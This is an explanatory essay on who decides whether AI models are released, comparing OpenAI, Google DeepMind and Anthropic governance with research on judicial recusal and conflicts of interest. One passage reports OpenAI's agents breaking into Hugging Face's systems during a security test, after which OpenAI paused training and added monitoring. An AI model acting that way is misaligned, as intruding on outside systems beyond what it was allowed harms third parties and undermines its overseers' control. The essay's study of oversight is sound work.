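# Separating safety decisions from release decisions at AI developers: recusal, independence and outside trust

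## Who decides that an AI model is safe to release, and what do they stand to gain?

An AI developer trains artificial intelligence models and sells access to them. Before a new model reaches customers, someone has to make a release decision, choosing whether to make the model available outside the company or hold it back. That person currently nearly always works for the developer, which earns money if the model is released. Courts, drug regulators and audit firms face similar conflicts of interest, in which a person has a stake that could sway their judgement. They ask that person to step aside, or they give the decision to someone who has no stake in it. Adopting these practices might improve release decisions. It might also make outsiders trust the decisions more, even if the decisions themselves don't change.

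Many of the larger developers have published safety frameworks, which set out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. All twelve have some provision for accountability, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. But METR counts intentions as provisions, so the total of twelve doesn't show how many companies have someone who could stop a launch.

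### From the first test to the go-ahead

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published enough of its procedure for an outsider to follow it from beginning to end. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm, which the company defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The areas are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs them while still in development.

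OpenAI's staff first put the model through automated evaluations, each with a preset score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. If doubt remains, they can run laboratory studies or bring in experts to attack the model. The company reserves a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, which leaves room for discretion beyond the scores. Testers have a stake in the result. AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, so a successful launch can make a tester richer, while reporting that the model may have crossed a threshold means extra work for colleagues and perhaps a missed launch date. But a tester's reputation may suffer if a danger she overlooked comes to light.

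The results go into a Capabilities Report. Staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence. These staff are assessing their own company's work, and they know which conclusion would allow the launch.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. The chief executive or a designee appoints members to one-year terms, picks the chair and decides on reappointment, so a member who objects too often could lose the seat.

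The chief executive, or someone they designate, decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. That person can decide without the group's advice (OpenAI says explicitly that the SAG cannot "filibuster") and also controls the resources for carrying out the framework. They probably gain as much from a release as anyone in the chain, because it brings in revenue, helps the company compete with rivals and pleases investors. A catastrophe could end the chief executive's job and perhaps the company, but it is uncertain, while the losses from a delay are certain and immediate.

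The board can then reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions and demand reports. A director who votes to reverse a launch decision has to oppose the chief executive and answer for the lost sales, while one who lets a doubtful launch go ahead risks her reputation only if harm follows. Directors also learn of most problems from the managers whose decisions they oversee.

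This procedure is changing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) relies on the 2025 text for who decides on deployment, but adds a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including the conditions under which that justification might stop holding. By August the company was rewriting the 2025 text itself, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages (sandboxed research, use by employees and release), with a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. Such a review ends in a safety sign-off if a named person or body formally states that the model meets the next stage's requirements. According to the post, the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, so it is unclear which decisions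 either body sees.

Other developers give the decision to similar people. At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google (2026), and a separate council includes senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names the laboratory's chief operating officer as co-chair of one internal review council and a co-founder as head of another. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the governance section of the laboratory's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) thin and criticises the company's reliance on internal judgement.

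Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives outsiders a larger role. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it publishes Risk Reports with some redactions and aims to have independent outsiders review them. In April 2026, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers, though this falls short of a power to stop a release (Anthropic, 2026).

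### Four kinds of conflict

The people in this chain have different kinds of stakes, and a remedy for one kind may not address the others. Shares and bonuses create a financial conflict, which is the easiest kind to see and measure. An organisational conflict arises when a reviewer reports to, or owes her job to, the person who wants to release the model; members of the SAG would be in that position even if they owned no shares. Personal conflicts come from careers, friendships, loyalty and attachment to a model after months of work on it. They can also favour caution, since a safety researcher whose reputation rests on finding dangers has a reason to find one.

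The institutional conflict is that the company itself profits from the release. Suppose OpenAI's chief executive stepped aside from one decision and named a deputy, as the framework already allows. The deputy would still draw her salary from the same revenue, work to the same launch date, rely on tests funded from the chief executive's budget, and return to working for the chief executive afterwards. Even if the decision went to a colleague who owns no shares, the company would still lose sales if he refused to approve the release, so changing who decides within the company cannot remove this conflict.

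A developer that writes its own safety framework can also rewrite it. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy comprehensively in February 2026, and in April clarified that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it. OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI acknowledges it publicly, and its safeguards stay stricter than the rival's.

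AI developers do not always put profit first, and in 2026 OpenAI took several steps that a company concerned only with its next launch would not have taken. In July, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models intended for deployment, put its largest planned training run on hold, and introduced new monitoring that adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's Astra model at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which obliged the company to add stronger safeguards. OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

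OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation in this episode put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories hold to comparable standards, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This account supports the company's case for common standards, but the incentive it describes against pausing is plausible enough. A developer also has reasons to avoid a disaster, but they are weaker than the public's, because most of the people a severe harm would kill or ruin have no share in the revenue.

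### Recusal and its parts

Recusal means stepping aside from one decision because of a conflict of interest, while keeping one's post. The idea comes from the courts. *Bias is Easy to Attribute to Others and Difficult to Discern* (Abella, 2020) defines it as the exclusion of a judge from an individual case because of bias or the appearance of bias. Strictly, a judge recuses herself, and a statute or a party's motion disqualifies her, but lawyers often use "recusal" and "disqualification" interchangeably.

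A complete recusal rule has five parts: disclosure of the interest, a test for which interests matter, someone to apply that test, a replacement to take over the decision, and a record of who stepped aside and why.

Under 28 U.S.C. 455, a federal judge in the United States must withdraw from any proceeding "in which his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". The test is whether a reasonable observer would have doubts, so a judge may have to withdraw even if nobody has proved bias and she is certain of her own fairness.

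Abella's main example is Justice Antonin Scalia's duck hunt with Vice President Dick Cheney. Three weeks after the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about Cheney's official actions, Scalia flew with him on a government plane and hunted with him and a group of friends for two days. The Sierra Club, a party to the case, asked Scalia to step aside and pointed out that eight of the ten largest American newspapers had called for it. He refused. He may have been impartial, but whoever lost the case would have had reason to doubt it.

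The example shows that "independence" can mean two things. Independence in fact is freedom from improper influence. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable outsider would believe, on the available evidence, that someone has that freedom. Judges are legally required to have both, because outsiders can't see into a judge's mind and because courts, as Abella stresses, have little force of their own and depend on the public accepting their rulings. Scalia may have been independent in fact without appearing so. A reviewer with "safety" in her job title may appear independent but not be, because the head of product renews her contract each year.

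A strict test for recusal can still come with a weak procedure. At the Supreme Court, each justice decides motions for their own recusal. The justices almost never explain these decisions, and nobody can review them. Nobody replaces a justice who withdraws, so a recusal alone can change the result. Abella notes that Justice Elena Kagan's recusal from the 2012 case on the Affordable Care Act would probably have deprived the majority of its fifth vote.

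OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has one of the five parts, a commitment to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. It has no rules on disclosing interests, which interests disqualify someone from a decision, or who would judge that. It lets the chief executive designate someone else to decide, but for managerial convenience rather than to address a conflict of interest.

### Trust, trustworthiness and what outsiders can see

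Outsiders may trust a decision-maker whether or not that trust is deserved. For a release decision, deserving it means that competent people judge the evidence honestly and can act on what they find. A company could announce that its chief executive will sit out a decision, then let a loyal deputy decide on the same evidence in the same way. That might raise trust without improving the decision. If the company instead doubled the time its testers have and told nobody, the decision would probably improve but trust would not change. Disclosure can even lower trust in an honest reviewer, by revealing that she owns shares people did not know about. A measure that raises trust alone is arguably worse than none, since people then rely on a judgement they ought to be checking.

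Users, the public, regulators, customers, investors and, to some extent, the company's own staff rely on a release decision they do not make. How well their trust can match the developer's trustworthiness depends on what they can observe. Users see how the model behaves and can read what the developer publishes, while the wider public has only the publications. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasoning for the decision, but it may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. Business customers can run their own trials and ask for security audits, though these audits concern the protection of data and systems more than the judgement to release. Regulators can draw on the model reports that OpenAI prepares under Californian and European rules, and on reports of certain serious incidents. Investors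 watch revenue and launch dates, so they notice a delay sooner than a weak test.

Employees can see the most, so they are best placed to check a release decision. At OpenAI, they can ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information, and can report suspected violations. Anthropic has a policy against retaliation and a channel for informal questions about possible breaches. But employees also stand to gain or lose with the company, so outsiders have the most reason to discount their judgment.

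The available remedies differ in how much they depend on the company's goodwill. The list below runs roughly from weakest to strongest, although a weaker type of measure that is run well can do more than a stronger type that exists in name only.

1. Disclosure tells others about the stake and leaves the person who holds it in charge of the decision.
2. Recusal takes that person out of one decision and leaves the stake, the post and the company's own interest as they were.
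3. Removal of the stake ends the interest itself, for instance by having a reviewer sell her shares or by taking launch targets out of her bonus.
4. A separate decision-maker, such as a board committee with a veto, has pay and a post that do not depend on the release, and can have the support of an internal audit unit that reports to the board.
5. An outside check gives people beyond the company's control access to the evidence, as with the four embedded assessors whose agreements with OpenAI Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes.
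6. A legal duty obliges the company to keep such arrangements in place, or to meet a standard of safety, whether or not that suits the business, and lets a regulator or a court penalise a breach.

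## Does recusal restore trust once people have seen a conflict of interest?

Lawyers have long assumed that when a judge with a conflict of interest steps aside, this restores trust in the judge, the court and the ruling. The political scientists Gibson and Caldeira looked for evidence of this, found none, and ran their own experiment, reported in *Campaign Support, Conflicts of Interest, and Judicial Impartiality* (2009). They concluded that recusal is "only a weak palliative". It restored some trust, but people still trusted a judge who had taken a litigant's money and then stepped aside much less than one who had refused the money and stepped aside.

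### The West Virginia experiment

Gibson and Caldeira based their story on a real dispute. Don Blankenship, the head of the coal company A. T. Massey, had spent more than $3 million helping Brent Benjamin win a seat on the West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals. When Massey appealed against a verdict, Benjamin refused to withdraw from the case. The court overturned the verdict three to two, with Benjamin voting for Massey, and the losing side appealed to the US Supreme Court.

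A survey firm telephoned a representative sample of West Virginians in early 2009. About 1,000 of them heard a short story about a Justice Anderson, whose election campaign had the backing of the head of Acme Insurance. Some years later, Acme asks Anderson's court to rule that it need not pay $40 million to another insurer, Zenith. Because of the earlier support, Anderson faces a request to step aside. The researchers varied four things:

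- **The kind of support.** Acme's head gave Anderson contributions that paid for television advertisements, or paid for advertisements himself without Anderson's involvement, or offered contributions that Anderson refused.
- **Its size.** The support was either small and unlikely to have affected the election, or large and likely to have affected it.
- **Recusal.** Anderson either agreed to step aside, or refused and voted.
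- **The ruling.** If Anderson stepped aside, his colleagues ruled either for or against Acme. If he stayed, Acme always won, and his vote was either decisive or unnecessary.

These combine into 24 versions, and each respondent heard one at random. Only 41 to 45 people heard each version, so most of the findings pool several versions.

Respondents then answered three questions. Can Anderson serve as a fair and impartial judge for West Virginia? How legitimate would the state's Supreme Court be if all its judges had joined it in circumstances like his? How likely would the respondent be to accept Anderson's decisions as impartial, fair and legitimate? Gibson and Caldeira combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more perceived impartiality and legitimacy.

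| Acme's support | Anderson stayed | Anderson stepped aside | Gain from recusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| He accepted contributions | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Acme's head bought advertisements independently | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| He refused contributions | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

Each score is an average over 162 to 176 people, and all three gains are statistically significant. On the fairness question alone, when Anderson had accepted contributions, recusal raised the share who thought he could be fair from 33.7% to 48.6%. About half of the respondents still did not say he could be fair, even after he recused himself.

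Who won made almost no difference to the score (0.01) in Gibson and Caldeira's regression, which held the other features of the story constant. This gives little support to the idea that people were simply pleased to see the insurance company lose, even though Acme lost only in versions where Anderson stepped aside.

The table shows that recusal added 0.13 whether Anderson had taken the money or turned it down, which the researchers did not expect. If recusal worked by neutralising a conflict, it should have helped most where the conflict was worst. Respondents may have been rewarding a judge for stepping aside when someone questioned his impartiality, largely regardless of how well founded the question was.

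### How much of the lost trust comes back

Calculating the share of lost trust that recusal recovers requires a score for Anderson without any conflict. The experiment didn't measure this, but two of the scores in the table could stand in for it.

The first is 0.69, the highest score, given to the judge who refused the money and also stepped aside. Taking the money and staying on the case lowered Anderson's score by 0.31 from that level (0.69 minus 0.38). Recusal restored 0.13 of that, or 42%.

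But a judge without a conflict would normally hear the case, so the better comparison may be the judge who refused the money and stayed on the case, who scored 0.56. Compared with that score, the loss is only 0.18, and recusal recovers 72% of it.

The 0.69 benchmark is flawed because it includes extra trust for stepping aside, which a judge with no conflict would have no reason to do. The 0.56 benchmark is probably too low, because that judge refused a request to withdraw and many respondents thought he had a conflict even though he had turned down the money. If a judge with no link to Acme would have scored above 0.56, the true recovery is less than 72%.

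The samples are also small for this calculation. If we treat the groups as simple random samples, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 25% to 60% for the first figure and roughly 40% to just over 100% for the second. "About half" would be a fair short answer, but it is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

The choice of benchmark matters even more with independent advertisements. Recusal raised the score from 0.51 to 0.59. This closed 44% of the gap to the first benchmark, 0.69, but exceeded the second, 0.56, so the repair was complete by the second benchmark.

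This may be why scholars describe the same finding so differently. In *Essays on Courts, Randomization, and Experiments*, a 2019 doctoral thesis at Columbia University, Thorley interprets Gibson and Caldeira's published articles as showing that a judge who steps aside can recover "much (but not all)" of the lost legitimacy, a much more favorable description than a weak palliative.

The numbers above come from a July 2009 draft. Gibson and Caldeira (2012) published the study under the same title in the *Journal of Politics*, and the published figures may differ in detail. The conclusion that recusal only partly repairs the damage appears in both the draft and Thorley's summary of the published study.

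*Judicial Impartiality, Campaign Contributions, and Recusals* (Gibson and Caldeira, 2013) reports a similar experiment with a nationally representative sample. Recusal again restored some perceived fairness, but not to the level people reported where there was no conflict. Independent support for a candidate also lowered perceived fairness again, which surprised the researchers. The national sample is a useful check because West Virginia was unusual. It was one of only a handful of states that chose Supreme Court justices in partisan elections, and 47% of respondents there had heard of the Benjamin dispute, although they reacted to the story much as the others did.

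### What does the damage

Taking the contributions did the most harm. In the West Virginia regression, which compares each feature of the story with the most favourable alternative, accepting the money lowered the score by 0.17, while independent advertisements lowered it by 0.07. Staying on the case lowered it by 0.09 when Anderson's vote made no difference to the result and by 0.15 when it decided the case. The public therefore objected less to a judge staying on when his vote didn't change the result, but the difference was modest.

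Among respondents who heard that Anderson had turned the contributions down, 49% were still fairly certain that he had a conflict of interest, compared with 75% when he had accepted them. When he refused the money but then stayed and cast the deciding vote, he lost 0.19, about as much as a judge who had accepted it (0.17). Gibson and Caldeira suggest that people read the offer as a sign of an existing relationship, since a company doesn't usually offer campaign money to a stranger. Inattention could explain part of the result, because only 58% of those told he had refused were fairly sure that he had received no contributions. Still, a rule that covers only money received would leave out refused offers, which also bother people.

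The size of the support, though, hardly mattered (0.01), although respondents noticed it. Two thirds of those who heard that the support was large were fairly sure it was substantial, compared with 38% of those who heard that it was small. In Thorley's survey, too, whether a judge raised $4,500 or $101,000 had no clear effect on ratings of his fairness or his court's legitimacy. The larger amount made people slightly more inclined to expect bias in a donor's case, but that result was no longer statistically significant after Thorley corrected for the number of comparisons he ran.

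Trust seems to depend more on how directly the interest bears on the case than on its amount. In *Breaking the bank*, Giallouri and Menounou (2024) showed people articles about US Supreme Court justices who had failed to recuse themselves. Support for the Court fell when the justice owned shares in one of the parties, but not when the justice owned shares in the party's industry. The experiment had no version in which the justice stepped aside, so it measured the loss of support but not whether recusal would restore it.

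These results weaken the case for recusal rules that apply only above a monetary threshold. Outsiders may well object even to a very small stake, at least if it is in the party whose case is being decided. There may still be good practical reasons to let someone with such a stake take part in the decision.

### What the questions measured

Gibson and Caldeira wanted to know whether recusal restores trust in the judge, the court and the ruling, but their three questions cover only the judge and the court. They didn't ask respondents whether the decision that the remaining judges reached without Anderson was fair, or whether Zenith's owners, for example, ought to accept it. This is a serious gap, because the usual point of a recusal is to protect the decision. It's quite possible that respondents trusted the ruling completely but still thought poorly of Anderson.

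A respondent could understand the recusal and still have some reason to give the judge a middling score. The fairness question asks whether he can be a fair judge for West Virginia, which covers every case he'll ever hear. Stepping aside from Acme's case does nothing about the next company that pays for his advertisements, and it doesn't undo his having taken the money. To the extent that respondents reasoned this way, their lack of trust counts against the judge more than against recusal as a remedy.

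Other experiments also find that people hold the individual responsible. In a report in Wisconsin Law Journal (2023), researchers described testing reactions to ethical, financial and sexual scandals involving hypothetical Supreme Court nominees and lower-court judges. The public punished the individual for all three types. Two of Gibson and Caldeira's three questions are about Anderson personally, so a score based on them will stay low as long as people hold his conduct against him.

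The question about the court has a different problem. It asks respondents to imagine that all the judges had been selected in the same circumstances as Anderson. Where he had accepted contributions, they were therefore rating a court on which every judge had accepted contributions from a litigant, not the colleagues who decided Acme's case without him.

Inattention probably made recusal look less effective than it was. Of the respondents who were told that Anderson had stepped aside, 31% were still fairly certain that he had voted. People who missed the recusal could hardly give him credit for it, so the effect on those who noticed it was presumably larger than 0.13.

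The experiment shows that people think better of a judge who steps aside than of one who doesn't, but it didn't test whether recusal restores lost trust. Each person heard one complete story and rated it straight away, and the researchers compared one group with another. Nobody learned of the conflict, lost trust, and then heard that the judge had withdrawn. The results therefore can't settle whether somebody who has distrusted a judge for months would trust the judge again after a recusal.

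### Credit for stepping aside, or blame for refusing

In all 24 versions, Anderson is asked to step aside, so when he stays on the case he is rejecting a direct challenge to his impartiality. The West Virginia design therefore cannot show whether the gain from recusal comes from approval of judges who withdraw or disapproval of judges who refuse.

In June 2018, Thorley surveyed 1,038 people online in states that elect judges, a third of them in Florida. He mainly wanted to test the US Supreme Court's claim that the public loses confidence in judges who ask for campaign money in person, but his survey also varied whether a judge recused himself. Its story is about George Anderson, who runs for a trial court in a fictional Florida county. In one ending, the newly elected Anderson realises that some of his donors will appear before him as parties or attorneys, and he removes himself from any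 case involving a donor, leaving other judges to take over. In another, he decides not to remove himself. A third ending doesn't mention the matter.

Thorley scored the answers from 1 to 4, with lower scores being better. One sentence in the thesis states the result backwards, but the scale and the tables are clear. The averages below are for respondents who were told that Anderson had actively sought donations.

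| Question | Refused to step aside | Stepped aside | No mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can he be fair and impartial? | 2.26 | 1.85 | 1.90 |
| Is the court legitimate? | 2.32 | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Would a donor's case bias him? | 2.92 | 2.69 | 2.72 |

On all three questions, the judge who stepped aside did better than the one who refused to. Thorley puts the differences at 0.43, 0.33 and 0.21 points after adjusting for respondents' characteristics. By comparison, the fairness rating fell by 1.1 points in a version where the candidate openly promised extra consideration to lawyers who donated. The third recusal result narrowly misses the threshold Thorley set to correct for multiple comparisons, with a p-value of 0.006 against 0.005, although he says all three pass. The third question is also awkward, because respondents had to imagine a donor's case before a judge who had just said he wouldn't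 hear any.

In the last column, people rated the judge who stepped aside about the same as the judge whose conflicts never came up. Thorley concludes that respondents both disliked the refusal and appreciated the recusal, but his numbers support the first claim much better than the second. Refusing clearly lowered the fairness rating, by about 0.35 points from that baseline. Stepping aside raised it by only about 0.05 points, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, so there may still be a modest reward for recusal.

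If that is right, recusal mostly prevents the loss of trust that would follow if a decision-maker were openly challenged and refused to withdraw. Withdrawing would gain little public trust if nobody had noticed the conflict. This fits the West Virginia result, where Anderson gained as much from stepping aside when he had refused the money as when he had accepted it. It also gives people in his position an incentive to keep quiet about their conflicts and withdraw only when caught.

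Thorley's result is also the closest thing to full repair in this literature, since recusal put the judge level with one whose conflict had not surfaced. But his benchmark is a soft one. The respondents in the "no mention" group knew that Anderson had raised campaign money and were simply never told that his donors would turn up in court. The recusal itself was more thorough than in West Virginia too. This Anderson acts without being asked, withdraws from every case that involves a donor, and has other judges to replace him. Any of these might make people more forgiving, and Thorley did not vary them separately. (Whether real judges behave like this is another matter, and his field experiment gives reason to doubt it.)

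### Prior goodwill

Even where Anderson had taken the contributions and refused to step aside, a third of the West Virginia respondents thought he could be fair. The features of the story together explained only 9% of the variation in the scores, so most of the disagreement came from differences among the respondents.

How much accepting contributions lowered Anderson's score depended partly on how people already felt about the court. Gibson and Caldeira asked seven questions about people's general support for it, such as whether it could usually be trusted to make decisions that were right for the state, and counted the supportive answers. Accepting contributions lowered the score by 0.26 among people who gave no supportive answers, but by only 0.05 among those who gave seven, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. Political scientists call this general support a reservoir of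 goodwill. People who have come to trust an institution over the years give it the benefit of the doubt when something looks bad.

Goodwill softened the blow from the conflict itself. There was no sign that it made recusal any more or less effective.

Expectations mattered as well. About half of the respondents (49%) said it was very important for a good judge to refuse all campaign contributions, and they marked Anderson down by a further 0.15 when he accepted them. The others penalized him less because they had not expected a judge to refuse all contributions.

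Feeling close to a judge, as distinct from being loyal to the court, does not seem to protect support for the court. In Giallouri and Menounou's experiment, support for the Court fell more among people who shared the ideology of the justice who had failed to step aside than among others. Perhaps they felt let down by a justice on their own side rather than inclined to make excuses.

Public goodwill toward the courts has probably shrunk since 2009. Judicature, a journal about the courts, reports that the share of Americans with high trust in the US Supreme Court fell from 75% in 2005 to 53% in 2023. State courts have lost less. Confidence in them fell from 62% in 2006 to 53% in 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Judiciary seen more favorably by recent jurors*. If goodwill limits the damage from a conflict of interest, as it did in West Virginia, the same conflict would do more damage today.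 It would do even more to an institution that never had a court's standing, which may be true of an AI company.

Loyal supporters discount a judge's conflict of interest whether or not the judge deserves their goodwill, so the people who trust an institution most are the least likely to notice when it stops being trustworthy.

### Outside the courts

Evidence from other fields is thinner, and it gives little reason to expect that recusal would do better there. *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* describes two experiments in which people considered a hypothetical partnership to study the health risks of trans fats. Some versions of the partnership included an industry partner. Respondents judged whether the researchers would listen to a range of voices and minimize bias. The paper concludes that procedures for managing a conflict may do little to change how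 fair people think the research is. This result is more discouraging than any in the studies of judges, but the procedures were meant to manage a whole partnership, so it may not apply to one person's withdrawal.

*The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments, with 1,766 participants in total, on advisers who have to disclose a conflict of interest. Trust in the advisers fell even when their advice was good, when recipients had all the information they needed to see that, and when the advice went against the adviser's own interests. People similarly thought less of Justice Anderson after learning of his connection to Acme, even though he had behaved well by turning down its money.

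Announcing a recusal also announces the conflict. Someone who had never heard of the conflict learns of it and the remedy together, and on Thorley's figures their effects on trust roughly cancel out. None of these experiments found that stepping aside significantly reduced trust in a judge. But the political scientist Alex Badas told Newsweek that justices who withdraw without giving a reason may draw attention to how much of the Supreme Court's work happens out of public view. Gibson and Caldeira suspect that frequent recusals would do more harm than a single one, because people would draw general conclusions about officials and their donors. This remains untested, because their respondents heard about only one judge stepping aside from one case.

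## Do people with conflicts step aside, and do decisions change when they do?

People with a conflict of interest seldom step aside when the choice is theirs, even after someone points out the conflict. The most direct evidence comes from Wisconsin, where researchers wrote to 28 trial judges asking them to withdraw from cases argued by lawyers who had donated to their campaigns. Eight disclosed the donation on the record, but hardly any withdrew. It is harder to know whether withdrawing would have changed the rulings. Studies of the US Supreme Court and of drug advisory committees suggest that one person's absence rarely changes a result unless the vote is close.

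### Letters to judges in Wisconsin and Texas

Thorley ran the experiment with four colleagues and describes it as the first randomised field experiment on judges in active cases. From October 2014, the team searched newly filed civil cases in Wisconsin each week for lawyers who had given at least $200 to the presiding judge's campaign. They left out small claims and routine paperwork such as name changes, and intervened only if the judge had not yet done anything substantial.

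The "Judicial Integrity Project", based at a Fordham University research centre, wrote to a random selection of these judges and asked each to hand the case to a colleague. Each letter named the case, the lawyer and the amount donated. The Wisconsin sample had 60 cases, 28 with a letter and 32 without, and the donations averaged $331. The team also tracked 210 similar cases outside the experiment.

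Judges who received no letter withdrew from 14 of 242 cases, just under 6%. The donation was probably the reason in fewer than 14, since one of these judges cited a close relationship with the parties. The donation did not appear in any of the 242 case records.

| Outcome in Wisconsin | No letter | Letter | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge recused | 3.2% | 3.5% | +1.8 points |
| Case moved to another judge for other reasons | 16.1% | 11.4% | −0.7 points |
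| Judge disclosed the donation | 0% | 31.9% | +33.7 points |
| Donor lawyer left the case | 9.7% | 11.7% | +5.0 points |

The percentages are weighted because some cases were more likely than others to receive a letter. The last column also adjusts for features such as the size of the donation, so it doesn't match the simple difference between the percentages.

Only the effect on disclosure is statistically significant. The estimate for recusal has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an increase of about ten points, though the letters clearly did not persuade most judges to recuse themselves. The evidence for an effect on disclosure is much stronger, but the researchers counted judges as disclosing even if they only placed the letter in the court file. Some of these judges may have been protecting themselves against a charge of private correspondence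 about a case, with little thought of helping the other side.

No lawyer asked for a new judge in any of the 60 cases, including the eight in which the judge disclosed the donation. This is discouraging for the many reformers who hope that disclosure will prompt the disadvantaged side to ask, although eight cases is a small sample. If a quarter of lawyers would ask once they knew about a donation, there would still be a one in ten chance of seeing no requests in eight cases.

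The letters also did not make judges more likely to disclose or withdraw in later cases with a similar conflict, according to *Campaign Donations, Judicial Recusal, and Disclosure* (Krasno, Green and colleagues, 2021). The letters presumably had not persuaded them that the donations were a problem.

In the Texas half of the experiment, in Harris County, no judge withdrew in the 17 cases with a letter or the 53 without, and one disclosed a donation. In October 2016, a lawyer on the court's staff wrote that the judges could not consider private requests of this kind and that further letters would get the same response. Some judges had told the court's administrators about the letters and may well have told each other, which would make the cases with and without letters harder to compare. Thorley therefore relies mainly on the Wisconsin results.

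Under Wisconsin's rules, a lawful campaign contribution does not by itself require a judge to withdraw, so the judges who stayed were using discretion they had under the rules. However, the official comments say judges should disclose anything the lawyers might consider relevant to recusal. The contributions were also small, but Thorley cites earlier counts from higher courts with similar results. Ohio Supreme Court justices withdrew nine times in 215 cases involving donors. A study of 425 Louisiana Supreme Court cases found no recusals and no disclosures, though some donations exceeded $35,000.

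### Why judges stay and lawyers keep quiet

Thorley thinks most judges sincerely try to do their best, and he attributes their reluctance to step aside mainly to the drawbacks recusal has for them. A judge usually rules on requests for her own recusal, under a loose standard. If she grants one, she seems to admit that she should have raised the matter first. Many judges also see withdrawing as failing to do their job. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that the law could not suppose a judge to be biased, and Thorley sees the same attitude in American courts today.

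When a judge steps aside, someone also has to transfer the files and reschedule the hearings, and a new judge has to learn the case. An elected judge who withdraws whenever a donor appears in a case also gives donors less reason to contribute. Alabama once passed a law requiring recusal when a lawyer or party had given more than $4,000. The law never came into force, but lawyers became 81% less likely to give more than that amount. *Recusal as Remedy* (Edelstein and Benesh, 2024) likewise suggests that strict recusal rules may discourage donors. That might be good for the public, but it gives judges a reason to oppose such rules.

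A lawyer on the other side has more to gain from a recusal, but also risks a good deal by asking for one. The lawyer would be questioning the character of a judge who will probably refuse the request and then decide the case. Lawyers also meet the same judges repeatedly. In Thorley's data, some of the donor lawyers argued more than 20 cases before the same judge within two years. The lawyer therefore has to think about future cases, even though the client may care only about this one. Many lawyers have also donated to judges themselves, and would look hypocritical if they objected to someone else's donation.

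Thorley quotes one Texas lawyer who had several times thought a client would be better off with another judge, but knew the judge would refuse to step aside and saw no point in the risk of asking. In *The Failure of Judicial Recusal and Disclosure Rules* (Thorley, 2023), the published version of the study, he doubts that more disclosure will help much. His data show that lawyers stayed quiet, but not why. They may have feared the judge, or thought a $300 donation was too trivial to mention.

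There is some evidence that donations to judges influence their rulings. Research cited by Thorley found that judges who could stand for re-election favoured past contributors more than judges who could not. Public Citizen's *The relationship (if any) between judicial campaign contributions and judicial outcomes* summarises a study of several states by Ryan Rebe, which found that parties appealing to state supreme courts won more often when their lawyers had given to the judges. Judges who had won by a landslide were less likely to vote with their contributors. Lawyers may give to judges who already agree with them, which would produce a link between money and rulings even if the money changed nothing, but this does not easily explain why the link is weaker among judges who hold safe seats or cannot stand for re-election.

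### Judging one's own bias

Even a judge who cares nothing for donations or reputation may misjudge whether to recuse herself, because people tend to overlook their own biases while readily seeing bias in others. Emily Pronin and her colleagues named this tendency the "bias blind spot" in 2002. In their experiments, people who had just shown a bias and then heard an explanation of it still did not admit to being as prone to it as their peers.

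In *Refocusing Recusals*, Marbes gives three reasons why people miss their own bias. First, they like to think well of themselves. Second, they judge themselves by looking inward for a bad motive and conclude they are fair when they find none, but they judge other people by their actions and what they stand to gain. Third, they tend to believe they see the world as it is, so anyone who disagrees must be mistaken or biased.

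Marbes's main example is Justice Benjamin of West Virginia, whose refusal to step aside inspired the survey experiment on Justice Anderson. The losing side asked him three times to withdraw and presented a poll in which 67% of West Virginians doubted he could be impartial, but he remained certain that he could. Marbes thinks judges in his position are usually sincere, if naive.

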